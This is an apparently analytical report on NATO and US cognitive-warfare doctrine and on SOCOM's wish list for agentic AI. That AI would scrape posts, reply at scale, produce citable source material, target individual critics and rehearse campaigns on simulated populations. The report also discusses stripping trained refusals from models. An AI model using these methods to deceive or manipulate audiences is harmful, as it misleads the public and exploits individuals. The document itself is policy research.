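# Military cognitive warfare and the demand for persuasive AI

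## Military influence, AI persuasion and the question of pressure

Armed forces try to change what people believe and decide as well as what they can physically do. They drop leaflets, run radio stations and social media accounts, brief journalists, and mislead enemy commanders about where an attack will come. AI systems that write fluently in many languages can now do part of this work. NATO and the United States discuss this kind of influence work as cognitive warfare, which means deliberately affecting how people perceive, think, decide and act to gain an advantage over an adversary. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which runs much of the US military's influence work and buys tools for it, wants AI to increase the scale of influence operations, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*.

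The companies that build the most capable AI models also sell to governments, and they publish rules on how customers may use their products. Military demand for persuasive AI could exist without pushing these companies to build it, because they might all refuse. A company might also build a persuasive model for reasons unrelated to any military.

### How armed forces organise influence work

The US military separates its influence work chiefly by audience and by whether the message may mislead. Military information support operations (MISO), commonly known as psychological operations, are aimed at foreign audiences, which can be hostile, neutral or friendly. The joint definition, which appears in the U.S. Space Force's *Operations in the Information Environment* (2025), covers planned operations that convey selected information to these audiences "to influence their emotions, motives, objective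 reasoning" and ultimately their behaviour. Under an older manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, an air strike that terrifies a garrison counts as MISO only if its main purpose is to change attitudes and behaviour.

Public affairs officers speak openly to the home public, the press and foreigners, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023) makes accuracy part of their job. Military deception targets particular adversary decision-makers and tries to make them do something, or fail to do something, that helps the deceiver. Andrew Lohn, a former US National Security Council official, gave The Intercept the example of foreign soldiers who expect a raid by helicopter on Wednesday morning when it will come by boat on Tuesday night. NATO gives public affairs staff no role in planning or carrying out deception, but the Joint Chiefs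 let MISO units support it and tell commanders to weigh the benefit against a loss of credibility with the media and local people.

The meaning of "information operations" varies more. In NATO it is a staff function, in which officers analyse audiences and coordinate everything a headquarters does to affect people's minds, which can include destroying a transmitter. In US doctrine it once meant five activities (psychological operations, deception, operations security, electronic warfare and computer network operations). The Pentagon has since replaced the term with "operations in the information environment", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). In common speech it often means a disinformation campaign. "Influence operation" is a broader term for any organised effort, open or covert, to change the beliefs or behaviour of a chosen audience. *The Strategic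 Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025) treats these activities as capabilities that serve a wider contest, so cognitive warfare does not replace them.

Military influence work is old, and its name keeps changing. In 1945 Eisenhower counted psychological warfare among the notable military developments of the Second World War, and in one week of October 2001 American B-52s dropped more than ten million leaflets on Afghanistan. In 2010 the Department of Defense renamed psychological operations Military Information Support Operations (MISO), partly to shed the older term's bad associations. The administration began calling the department the Department of War in September 2025, and on 2 December the secretary restored the older term in the department's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). MISO and psychological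 operations mean the same thing, and many records from 2010 to 2025 use MISO. In 2026 the Army began merging its psychological operations and information operations specialists into one branch, Wasickanin reports in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (2026).

A MISO programme starts with a military aim and works down to observable behaviour. In one example from the Joint Chiefs, a commander wants a safe and secure environment in "Country X", so the MISO objective is a fall in violence there. In another, the objective is more support for a provisional government, and the behaviour to look for is people reporting insurgents to the local authorities. Analysts then study which groups could bring about the change and how open they are to influence. Writers and designers produce a series of messages for each group, the series goes up a chain of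 command for approval, and units or hired firms distribute it. Afterwards, analysts try to separate its effect from that of other events at the time. The defence secretary or the under secretary for policy approves the programme as a whole, including its themes, audiences and attribution, which determines whether and when the audience learns who is speaking.

Officers complain about how long all this takes. *New PSYWAR Course Strengthens Guard Capabilities* (Broker, 2026) quotes Brigadier General Isaac Martinez of the Army National Guard, who describes planners designing an operation and then waiting for a specialised group to carry it out. A language model could help at nearly every step, by summarising what an audience reads, drafting or translating messages, or sorting replies, even if it were not unusually persuasive.

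### Models, rules and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Its maker first trains it to predict very large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further by rewarding preferred answers, which shapes its skills, its tone and what it declines to do. Most customers use the model through servers controlled by the maker or a partner, who can usually watch for misuse and close accounts. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run or retrain it where the maker can't monitor its use or cut off access.

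A usage policy is a company's rules for what customers may do with its models. Customers accept it by contract, and the company enforces it through refusals trained into the model, automated filters and account bans. The company can rewrite the policy, or make an exception for one customer, without any change in the law.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The company uses the result to decide on safeguards before release. To test persuasion, researchers might record people's views on an issue before and after they talk with the model, then compare the shift with that of a control group. If the shift exceeds a level the company set beforehand, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. The usage policy, rather than the evaluation, determines which customers may use the ability and for what purposes.

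### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is a change in someone's beliefs or behaviour, and a model's persuasion capability is its measured ability to cause this by honest or dishonest means. Manipulation is defined by the means used. Harmful manipulation changes beliefs or behaviour by exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses, to the harm of the person or others. For example, one chatbot might talk a smoker into quitting by going through the evidence, while another might exploit a user's loneliness to sell a worthless investment. The second chatbot is manipulating the user, but a test that only compares views before and after could give both the same score.

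A true message can still exploit its audience's weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that propaganda can be misleading but true, and that factual information sometimes works better than deception. For example, someone could send frightened depositors an accurate report of a bank's troubles when it is most likely to start a run. Concealing the sender raises a separate issue, because it takes away one reason the audience might have had to discount the message, even if the message is sound.

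Military doctrine does not follow these distinctions. The definition of MISO lists emotions and objective reasoning together, so a leaflet explaining how to surrender safely and a broadcast that plays on a soldier's dread both qualify as MISO. Wasickanin, an Army public affairs officer writing in a personal capacity, describes an exercise in which students disrupt an enemy commander's decisions with techniques that exploit cognitive vulnerabilities. Those techniques are manipulative, but whether this is *harmful* manipulation depends on whether harm to an enemy commander in wartime counts, which a policy written with consumers in mind may not cover.

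### Training, releasing and permitting

A company could give in to military pressure in three ways. It could train a model to persuade, for instance by rewarding it each time a real or simulated reader changes position. It could release a model that persuades well, perhaps one it didn't build to persuade, since skill at explaining, arguing and reading an audience plausibly grows with general ability. Or it could let a customer use an existing model for influence work, by changing its usage policy, granting an exception, or not enforcing the policy.

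Military influence on training, release and permission would each leave different traces. Influence on training might show up in technical reports and job advertisements, or in tests where persuasion rises faster than a model's other skills. Influence on release would show in how a company treats its own thresholds when a model comes close to one, and influence on permission would show in policy texts and contracts. Evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. If each new model persuades better than the last, that is not evidence of military pressure on training, because general progress or demand from advertisers, sales teams and political campaigns would produce the same rise. Similarly, a contract that allows influence work does not show that the company trained a model for it.

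Of the three, permission is probably what a military customer needs most. Officers who complain about delay want a model that drafts quickly and does not refuse. But a model trained to refuse will keep refusing after the lawyers have changed the policy, so a customer who has won the right to use it may next ask for a version without the refusals. That change in training would remove a restraint without adding persuasive skill.

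### Four channels of pressure

Pressure here means that military demand leads a company to make a different decision than it otherwise would have. Outsiders cannot see what the company would have decided without that demand. Usually the best evidence they can find is a demand followed by a change, with a document or a witness connecting the two. Governments classify much of this activity, so a lack of public evidence does little to show whether pressure occurred. Most of the public record is American, which makes it a poor guide to other countries.

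Contract money is the simplest channel. A contract that paid a frontier developer specifically for persuasive messaging or for simulations of a target audience would be strong evidence, and stronger still if the developer then changed its models or rules to fit the work. A large general contract would be weak evidence, since the same models also write code and summarise reports. The case for this channel would be weaker if the money for influence work went to other firms, if it was trivial beside the developer's commercial revenue, or if a developer turned such work down without visible consequences.

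Contract terms can override a company's rules even where little money is at stake. An "any lawful use" clause replaces the company's usage policy with the law, so the military may use a model for anything legal. Its only direct effect is on what the military is permitted to do. The law restricts influence work only loosely. The statute in FindLaw's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* (2024) bars the Pentagon from spending on propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorises it, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the key terms are undefined and that it is unclear how the ban applies to operations in the information environment. Abroad, an operation that hides the American role normally requires a presidential finding, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that traditional military activities are exempt. In 2019 Congress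 also affirmed the defence secretary's authority to conduct military operations, including clandestine ones, in a provision printed in the U.S. Code's *Conducting of Military Operations in the Information Environment*.

To confirm this second channel, one would want the signed contract and an earlier company rule that forbade something the contract now allows. Penalties for a company that refused the clause would also be good evidence of pressure, whether or not the company gave in. A signed contract that kept the company's limits on influence work would be evidence against this channel, as would a case in which a company rejected the clause and kept the customer.

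Companies can also face pressure when no contract is on offer, from the argument that China and Russia already run AI-enabled influence campaigns at scale, that only AI can respond at that scale, and that a company withholding the capability therefore puts its own side at a disadvantage. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that countering such campaigns "likely requires AI at-scale responses", and Krewson wants NATO to be able to contest this space as well as defend it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the description of this work as defensive, because the same system would let the United States do what its adversaries do. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council disputes the premise that the campaigns work, and said in 2025 that AI tends to make them "stupider, not more effective".

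Detecting the accounts behind a hostile campaign and exposing who runs them are alternatives to running a campaign in response. They require models that can recognise manipulation more than models that can produce it. Rivals' capability could therefore be real and still not justify building or permitting a persuasive system. Evidence for this channel would be a company citing rivals when it loosens a rule or threshold on influence. If companies cite rivals only when they pay for detection, that counts against it. Stated reasons prove little on their own, though, because a company that simply wanted the revenue could also cite rivals.

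Indirect supply does not require a decision by the frontier company. According to the Joint Chiefs, MISO frequently relies on commercial services for producing and distributing material and for linguists, writers, research and polling. A contractor providing these services could build its product on a frontier model accessed through an ordinary business account, or on an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. Product documents naming the underlying model would confirm that contractors do this, as would a developer's report that it had caught such a contractor and closed the account. Evidence against it would include markedly worse results from open-weight models and cases of contractors who lost access to a frontier model and found no substitute.

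This last channel can work against the other three. A military that gets an adequate tool from a contractor has less reason to pressure the frontier company. The company may decide that its refusal changes nothing and is not worth the lost business, and drop the rule. If the military keeps pressing even when contractors can supply a substitute, either the substitute is not good enough or the military objects on principle to a supplier setting limits on its operations.

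## What NATO and US doctrine says about cognitive warfare

Military doctrine is a sensible first place to look for a demand for persuasive AI, because armed forces use it to set out what they expect to do and what they need. NATO separates doctrine, the guidance its officers follow now, from concepts, which propose how its forces should fight in future. Most of what NATO bodies have published on cognitive warfare consists of concepts, research, and articles by people who worked on them. A US law affirms the military's authority to run influence operations abroad, but by September 2026 the Pentagon had published no definition of cognitive warfare.

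### From "activities" to "the fight"

*Defining Cognitive Warfare* traces the term in print back to 1996 and reports that 94 per cent of the scholarly literature has appeared since 2021. NATO began to study the idea in 2020 at the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the command that works on how the alliance will fight in future. François du Cluzel, a French analyst, wrote the hub's founding study. He described cognitive warfare as "manipulation of the enemy's cognition" that could weaken, influence, delay or destroy the enemy, according to *Cognitive Warfare*, the 2025 chief scientist's report from the NATO Science & Technology Organization. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by design* also quotes him calling it "potentially endless", because no treaty or surrender could end it.

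*Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026) quotes the hub's aim as "not to attack what individuals think but rather the way they think". For example, a campaign might leave people with no idea which sources to believe, rather than just convince them of a false report that a bridge has fallen. The effect may last after they have forgotten the individual stories. The hub suggested that NATO add a "human domain" to the five domains it plans for (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), but NATO has not done so.

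NATO's leaders took up parts of this over the next few years. Their Warfighting Capstone Concept of 2021 made "cognitive superiority" one of five long-term aims for developing the alliance's forces, and in 2022 NATO's science board chose cognitive warfare as a research priority. In 2023, an exploratory concept from NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) defined cognitive warfare as activities, synchronised with other instruments of power, "to affect attitudes and behaviours" by influencing, protecting or disrupting the thinking of individuals and groups. A study by NATO scientists that year described the goal as exploiting "facets of cognition" to disrupt or change human decisions. More than 20 member nations were contributing to a full concept by July 2024, according to ACT's *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024).

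The Cognitive Warfare Concept that NATO approved in 2025 instead defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority". The definition adds that this fight takes "deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities" at every stage of competition. Tanna Krewson, the concept's architect, and Peter Clarke, a main author of NATO's strategic communications doctrine, quote the definition in *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

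| Text | What cognitive warfare is | What it acts on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du Cluzel, about 2020 | "manipulation of the enemy's cognition" | Populations, institutions and states | Weaken, influence, delay or destroy the enemy |
| ACT's exploratory concept, 2023 | Activities synchronised with other instruments of power | The thinking of individuals and groups, and through it their attitudes and behaviour | Gain an advantage |
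| NATO scientists' study, 2023 | Exploiting "facets of cognition" | Human decision-making | Disrupt, undermine, influence or modify decisions |
| Cognitive Warfare Concept, 2025 | "the fight for cognitive superiority" | Not specified | Gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage |

The exploratory concept defined cognitive warfare as something a force carried out, and an analyst could in principle check whether anyone's attitudes or behaviour had changed. The approved Concept defines it as a contest. The activities now appear in the definition's second sentence, where they include civilian ones and continue through peacetime. The definition no longer mentions attitudes, behaviour or whose minds are at issue.

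NATO's 2021 capstone concept explained "cognitive superiority" largely as understanding the operating environment and potential adversaries well enough that commanders can anticipate, decide and act. A model that sorts intelligence reports would serve that aim at least as well as one that writes propaganda, so an officer who asks for AI to win cognitive superiority may not be asking for persuasive AI.

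The old and new wordings are both still in use. NATO Allied Command Transformation's web page on cognitive warfare opens with the 2025 definition, but a few paragraphs later it describes the command as managing the "Exploratory Concept".

### Krewson's account of the new wording

Krewson's 2025 article is the fullest public explanation of the Concept, though it carries a disclaimer that the views are her own and not necessarily NATO's. She defines cognitive warfare as deliberately targeting human and machine cognition to influence how people think, feel and act. It can use any means, in any domain, at any stage from peace to war.

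The reference to machines becomes more important as headquarters rely on software to filter what commanders see. An enemy could plant forged reports where this software gathers its data and mislead a headquarters without persuading anyone. The NATO Science & Technology Organization likewise includes artificial cognition among the possible targets. Protecting it requires secure data and well-tested software, which a company could supply without building a persuasive model.

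Krewson's other main claim is that cognitive warfare is the fight itself, not a means of fighting. Krewson and Clarke compare it with submarine warfare, in which a torpedo is only an instrument. They imagine a campaign to break an enemy's will, in which a force uses leaflets and posts to tell enemy soldiers that their commanders have abandoned them, and bombards them heavily to make the abandonment feel real. The messages are propaganda. Psychological operations units write and deliver them, and information operations staff coordinate the force's other actions, including the bombing, to support them. Each of these is only one part of cognitive warfare.

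Under NATO and US doctrine, whether an act counts as cognitive warfare depends on its purpose. A commander who destroys a bridge to cut a supply route may also weaken the population's faith in its government, but that effect is a by-product. If the commander chose the bridge for what its loss would mean to the population, the same explosion is an act of cognitive warfare. Planners can apply this test by asking what they want an attack to achieve, but outsiders see only the explosion and have to guess the reason for it.

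Krewson relies on historical cases as evidence that cognitive warfare works. After the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Russian media, diplomats and networks of fake accounts spread competing stories about who was responsible. The United States hesitated and then accepted a deal brokered by Russia instead of launching strikes. Krewson treats this as victory through paralysed decision-making. But she also says that the Russian stories drew on public mistrust left over from the false weapons claims before the Iraq War, and that mistrust might have been enough to stop the strikes without Russian help. She also cites northern Mozambique, where insurgents spread graphic propaganda and false claims of captured territory. More than 400,000 people had fled by 2020, many of them because of online rumours. But the insurgents were also killing local leaders and attacking energy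 infrastructure, so it is hard to say how many people would have left anyway.

In her article, she presents AI mostly as a threat. She cites GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents describe a system for producing tailored propaganda, and she imagines an adversary who reads a target's smartwatch data and times messages for moments of stress or exhaustion. She concedes that none of this is new in kind, but argues that the technology is now faster and reaches further, and that its users know more about human behaviour.

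### What NATO's researchers say about AI

NATO's scientists also treat AI mainly as a way to extend older methods. The chief scientist's report, which is not an official NATO position, describes cognitive warfare as a convergence of psychological, information and cyber operations with machine learning that lets adversaries spread their agendas by exploiting human weaknesses. It lists three functions for NATO's own work: degrading adversaries' capabilities, improving human and technological cognition, and recovering from attacks. The second could cover almost any AI that helps a soldier process information.

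The report's research list is more specific. It includes an active project on "AI-based Assistance and Automation Systems" for cognitive warfare, a completed one on meaningful human control in information warfare, and two on how to evaluate simulators of social media and information operations. NATO is therefore studying how it could use AI itself, as well as how its enemies could use it. It is unclear from the titles whether any of the assistance systems would write messages for an audience.

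Korobeynikov and his co-authors give technology a smaller role. They wrote their paper for the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, which NATO accredits but which is outside its command structure. According to its disclaimer, the paper does not necessarily reflect the policy of either the centre or NATO. In their theory, a society holds together through shared standards of truth, an order of values, a sense of who belongs, trust in institutions and a common picture of the future. These depend on one another, so damage to one spreads to the others. If people stop trusting their sources of knowledge, they find it harder to weigh alternatives, then harder to agree on anything, and eventually they lose any shared picture of the future. They call the result cognitive decoherence, a condition in which the parts of a society still function but no longer work together.

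Korobeynikov and colleagues argue that technology speeds up a process whose causes lie in the society. They point out that the same recommendation algorithms have different effects in different countries, and cite reviews which found that most users see varied content and that algorithmic filtering explains only a limited share of political polarisation. They accept that synthetic media has some effects of its own. A deepfake that fools nobody can still make viewers more distrustful of everything they watch, and it helps liars dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. If they are right, an attacker gains more from knowing where a society is already divided than from having a more eloquent model.

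The theory is hard to test. ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology and cybersecurity, reports that it does not yet have indicators for the links between these layers or a way to track coherence, and that it was developed without primary field study. According to the theory, a successful attack is also invisible to its victims, who experience the induced change as their own thinking. If so, it is hard to tell a successful operation from an ordinary change of mind, and an absence of visible effects does not count against the theory.

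James Giordano of the US National Defense University, giving his personal views in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* (Giordano, 2026), lists five uses of AI: dividing populations into small segments, adjusting narratives in real time, spreading them automatically through bots, faking credibility with deepfakes and invented experts, and exploiting biases and fears. Only adjusting narratives and exploiting biases call for a model that is unusually good at changing minds. The other three uses depend mainly on data, volume or forgery.

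In its June 2026 newsletter, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) summarises a more practical study from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Researchers gave language models about 1,000 real texts in each of English, Lithuanian and Russian, and asked them to classify each text as positive or negative and as supporting or opposing actors such as Ukraine, Russia and NATO. The models did best in English and worst in Russian, where about one classification in three may be wrong. A small open-weight model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, performed best overall, and further training on the task helped more than better instructions or added examples. NATO could therefore download a modest model and adapt it for this kind of monitoring without help from a frontier company. The study did not test persuasion.

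### Defending and contesting

ACT's public language has become less defensive. In July 2024 it presented the Concept chiefly as a way to counter disinformation, protect military decisions from manipulation and strengthen public trust, although it also spoke of "proactively shaping the information environment". By September 2025 the first issue of its cognitive warfare newsletter, reprinted in part in Small Wars Journal's *NATO COGWAR Newsletter* (2025), offered to help the alliance "defend against and gain advantage in" cognitive warfare. In *The Battle for Minds* (2025), Admiral Pierre Vandier, who commands ACT, asked whether NATO can defend its "cognitive ground" and whether it can "shape the perceived battlespace of our adversaries".

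Vandier bases his case on the scale of the threat. He writes that Russia spends up to two billion dollars a year on cognitive warfare and attributes this figure to recent studies, but his endnote cites a single blog post.

The foreword to the chief scientist's report calls for investment in NATO's ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare" and refers to predicting and manipulating adversary behaviour, but the main text describes the underlying studies as taking "a purely defensive posture". Both could be true, since an alliance can do defensive research while its chief scientist wants a wider capability. Outsiders can check only part of the work. Of the 20 research activities that were complete, under way or awaiting approval by April 2025, NATO had cleared six for public release. The other 14 include "NATO Full Spectrum Cognitive Warfare". Some of the 14 may merely be unpublished,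 since they include work that NATO marks as unclassified.

Krewson, who had already called for NATO to contest this space, goes furthest. In the June 2026 newsletter she argues that the main danger is what she calls identity-based manipulation, which exploits people's sense of who they are and where they belong and can use true information as well as false. She wants NATO to counter it and, where law and ethics allow, to "generate effects against adversarial audiences". By September 2026 she and Clarke were calling for "persistent narrative offense", with standing authority to act in peacetime without NATO's members having to agree on each operation.

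The proposal is narrower than the phrase "cognitive warfare" suggests. Civilian institutions in each country would protect the home population, and NATO's military would direct its efforts only outward. It would mostly use true statements under its own name and deceive only military opponents. The model is Britain's response to the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, when the government released intelligence identifying Russia's military intelligence service as responsible. Almost 30 countries then expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. A company could help with this kind of campaign and still forbid deceptive influence operations.

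Krewson and Clarke also concede that there is little evidence that influence operations of any kind work, and that the disclosures of 2018 and early 2022 did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They therefore set a lower goal than persuasion, which is to make an adversary spend time and money policing its own information space. For that purpose, producing a lot of material quickly may matter more than making each item convincing.

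Krewson wrote or co-wrote several of these texts, so they are not independent signs of a shift across NATO. She is wary of technical solutions. In the June 2026 newsletter she writes that the answer "cannot just be another digital or AI-based tool", and she wants people to stay in control of both offensive and defensive work.

### American authority without a definition

In the United States, the legal authority came before the theory. Section 1631 of the defence act for fiscal 2020, enacted in 2019, covers military operations in the information environment and lists influence as one of their purposes. It applies to operations short of hostilities and outside areas of active fighting. It also classes clandestine operations as traditional military activities, so they need no presidential finding, but the Pentagon must brief the defence committees of Congress every quarter.

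Limits are stricter at home. Robert Green, an independent researcher, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026) that American laws and norms prohibit the military and the intelligence agencies from collecting data on Americans or conducting influence operations against them. These rules, like the ban on domestic propaganda, depend on who the audience is. They do not single out language models, so using one to write for readers abroad raises no special difficulty. The rules are harder to apply when Americans see a message meant for foreigners on the same platform.

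Congress asked for more clarity in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) records. Charles Cleveland, Daniel Brookes and David Maxwell describe the request in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026). By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had to complete four tasks:

- define cognitive warfare;
- relate it to existing doctrine;
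- identify which organisations are responsible for it;
- assess the value of "narrative intelligence" to cognitive warfare, information operations and irregular warfare.

Narrative intelligence is intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build. The committee that made the request had complained that the Pentagon often conflates information warfare, information operations, cyberwarfare, cognitive warfare and influence operations. Cleveland and his co-authors welcomed the tasks and recommended NATO's scientific report as a starting point. Two of them have a stake in the outcome, since Cleveland chairs the National Center for Narrative Intelligence and Brookes runs it.

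The deadline passed without a public definition, according to Green's essay of 9 September 2026, and that year's National Defense Strategy did not supply one either. The Pentagon may have answered the committees privately, so a definition may still exist. Green reports that by early June people were arguing about whether the term described anything new, and some called the concept dead on arrival inside the Pentagon. At about the same time, the Senate Armed Services Committee was in effect asking for more cognitive warfare. It concluded that the Pentagon lacked the strategic clarity and operational capability for an effective campaign, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (2026).

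The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), went to the full Senate on 15 June 2026 with a section headed "Report on emerging technology and cognitive warfare". In the House, an amendment from Representative Trent Kelly would replace "Military information support operations" with "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare" in the law that lists the activities of special operations forces, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Another, from Representative Joe Wilson, would require the defence secretary to decide whether information is a warfighting domain. These proposals will become law only if both chambers keep them in the final act.

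Kelly's amendment fits badly with NATO's Concept. It would make cognitive warfare an activity of American special operations forces, while Krewson and Clarke insist that nobody carries it out. It would also add the term to the statute governing SOCOM before the Pentagon had published a definition.

### A new kind of warfare or a new name

In 2024, Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg criticised ACT's exploratory concept for "conceptual stretching", which means covering so many cases that a concept no longer separates one thing from another. In their view, the boundaries of cognitive warfare blur into those of information warfare, hybrid threats and foreign information manipulation, which makes the idea hard to study empirically. Korobeynikov and colleagues take up the criticism and add that definitions based on effects are prone to this problem, because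 almost any message that changes someone's attitude could count as cognitive warfare.

The 2025 definition came after that critique but does not resolve it. NATO now applies the term to the whole contest, so bombing, blackouts and troop movements count as cognitive warfare whenever someone orders them for their effect on minds. *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, an essay by 360isr, objects that if cognitive warfare is only the contest itself, no commander can assign it to a unit, give it a budget or assess whether it worked. The Concept's defenders often liken cognitive warfare to electronic warfare, but the essay counters that American doctrine defines electronic warfare as an action, such as jamming a radar.

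The person whose online post prompted the essay replied that 360isr had relied on an early draft, that NATO had rewritten the text extensively, and that its Military Committee had endorsed the version that calls cognitive warfare the fight itself. The reply settles NATO's definition but does not answer the point about budgets. In a further comment, someone asked for the 2025 and 2026 texts to be made public.

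Other critics think NATO has renamed something old. *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective* (2025) describes cognitive warfare as a continuation of Second World War propaganda, Cold War psychological operations and recent Russian campaigns. The bridge example supports this view, because Krewson and Clarke's test of purpose is nearly the same as the one the Joint Chiefs' older manual applied to air strikes.

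Defenders of the concept have several answers, not all of which help their case. Krewson and Clarke use "hybrid" to describe how a state combines its instruments and "cognitive" to describe what it aims them at. An attack on a power grid can therefore be hybrid in method and cognitive in purpose if the real target is public confidence in the government. The distinction is usable, but it again depends on knowing the attacker's intention. *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* argues that cognitive warfare is more than psychological operations with better tools because its methods also include drugs, directed energy and gene editing. Those methods would certainly be new, but including them stretches the concept even further.

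The chief scientist's report distinguishes cognitive warfare from psychological operations more carefully. Psychological operations have approved audiences and defined objectives. Cognitive warfare need not have either, and those who wage it may set out to cause confusion without knowing what behaviour will follow. Russia's response to the Salisbury poisoning fits this description well, since officials and media offered dozens of incompatible explanations, but NATO's own practice fits it less well because its psychological operations still need approved audiences.

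Green argues that personal data is what makes cognitive warfare new. Mass propaganda sent everyone the same message, whereas someone with stolen medical, financial and social media records can tailor a message to each person, and a language model can write for millions of profiles at once. His definition would make data protection part of the response and would involve agencies that have never seen themselves as part of a conflict. This is the most useful of the defences because researchers can test the claim it rests on, that tailoring messages to individuals changes minds more than older methods did. If that claim is false, the case for a new name is weak.

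### What doctrine can show about demand

These texts are good evidence that senior NATO officials want the ability to shape how adversaries see a conflict, and that members of Congress want the Pentagon to take cognitive warfare more seriously. NATO authors repeatedly cite AI as a reason for urgency. A company that wanted to justify looser rules on influence work could quote Vandier or the chief scientist.

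NATO's definitions are poor evidence of what anyone will buy. None of them includes a requirement for a persuasive model or names a supplier, and the ACT newsletter's only mention of its own use of commercial AI is a note that it made some pictures with Gemini and ChatGPT. Even if NATO agreed on a requirement, its members might not meet it. Krewson and Clarke report that member nations have left unmet most of the capability requirements that NATO's defence planners set for strategic communications. National forces make the spending decisions, and in the United States the clearest public statement of what such a force wants from AI is a SOCOM wish list.

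## What procurement records show the US military wants to buy

SOCOM's wish list describes a persuasive AI system in more detail than any NATO definition does. According to The Intercept, which reported on the document in August 2025, SOCOM wants software that can read what people post online, reply to them, write material for the replies to cite, study the people who object, and rehearse campaigns on a simulated population. There is less public information about what the US military has bought, and most of it concerns software that tracks what other people are saying, with humans doing the persuading.

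### The SOCOM document, function by function

SOCOM's main argument for such a system is that the information environment "moves too fast" for its people to engage an audience online. It hopes a purpose-built program would let it "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". It wants what the industry calls an "agentic" system, in which a team of language models, each with its own role, works through a series of steps with little human instruction.

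SOCOM asks for "automated systems to scrape the information environment, analyze the situation" and respond. These systems would first copy posts in bulk, then presumably sort them by subject, language and attitude. A model does not need to be persuasive to do this. In the study from NATO's centre in Riga, a small open-weight model did best at a similar job.

SOCOM wants the same system to then reply to posts with messages that serve MISO objectives. Persuasive skill would help, but so would plain fluency in the right language. Approval is the harder problem, because under US doctrine a series of messages goes up a chain of command before anyone distributes it, which takes too long for software meant to reply within seconds. Commanders could approve themes and limits in advance and let the software write within them. They could also have an officer check every reply, but that would lose much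 of the speed SOCOM is asking for.

The Intercept put the vaguest phrase, "suppress dissenting arguments", in its headline. It could mean answering critics so well that they lose support, burying their posts under friendly ones, or getting platforms to remove those posts. Only the first requires a persuasive model. SOCOM also wants the system to "produce source material that can be referenced to support friendly arguments". For example, the software might write a news article about a militia's crimes and then post comments that cite it. Even if the article were accurate, readers who took it and the comments for independent sources would overestimate how many people held the view.

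SOCOM also wants to target its critics individually. The program should be able to "access profiles, networks, and systems of individuals or groups" who try to discredit its messages, and use what it learns to write "a more targeted message to influence that specific individual or group". Reading a public profile is ordinary research, but accessing someone's "systems" sounds like hacking, though the drafter may not have meant anything that specific. This function depends more on persuasion capability than the others, because a committed critic is harder to persuade than a casual reader. It also comes closest to harmful manipulation, if the software searches a person's history for weaknesses. It would be hard to confine to foreigners, because critics include American outlets such as The Intercept, which exposes American campaigns. A system that targeted critics automatically would first have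 to identify those it was forbidden to target.

Finally, SOCOM wants to rehearse campaigns with AI agents. Some agents would play the members of a planning team, with suitable skills and personalities. Others would be "agent-based replicas of individuals and groups", on which planners could test a campaign, and eventually there would be "comprehensive models of entire societies". One way to run such a test is to give a language model a profile (a 40-year-old shopkeeper in a particular town, with particular grievances), show it a draft message and record its response. Planners would repeat this for thousands of profiles and keep the drafts that did best. The results depend on how accurate the replicas are, and they are likely to be least accurate for the societies that planners know least about.

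The simulation is the item on the list most directly relevant to how companies train models. A simulated audience that scores messages could also supply the rewards for training a model to write more persuasive ones. SOCOM asks only for testing, and a contractor could attempt the training with an open-weight model. But a developer that sold SOCOM a good simulator would have built much of what it needed to train a model to persuade.

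### A wish list, and SOCOM's reply

The document lists technology that SOCOM hopes to buy within five to seven years, and is not an order for any of it. The influence software appears alongside cameras, sensors and directed-energy weapons. An earlier SOCOM announcement, reproduced in The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023), has the same time horizon. In it, SOCOM invited companies, universities, laboratories and individuals to send in white papers (short proposals) at any time over five years. SOCOM reserved the right to change its topics and did not have to fund any of the proposals.

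The 2025 document is probably a later version of that announcement, since it comes from the same acquisition organisation. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* reports that SOCOM amended its technology announcement in the summer of 2025, two weeks after the Pentagon awarded $200 million contracts to several vendors for "frontier AI" projects. The timing is only weak evidence that the two are linked. According to DefenseScoop, the agentic AI in the amendment was for making unmanned vehicles more autonomous.

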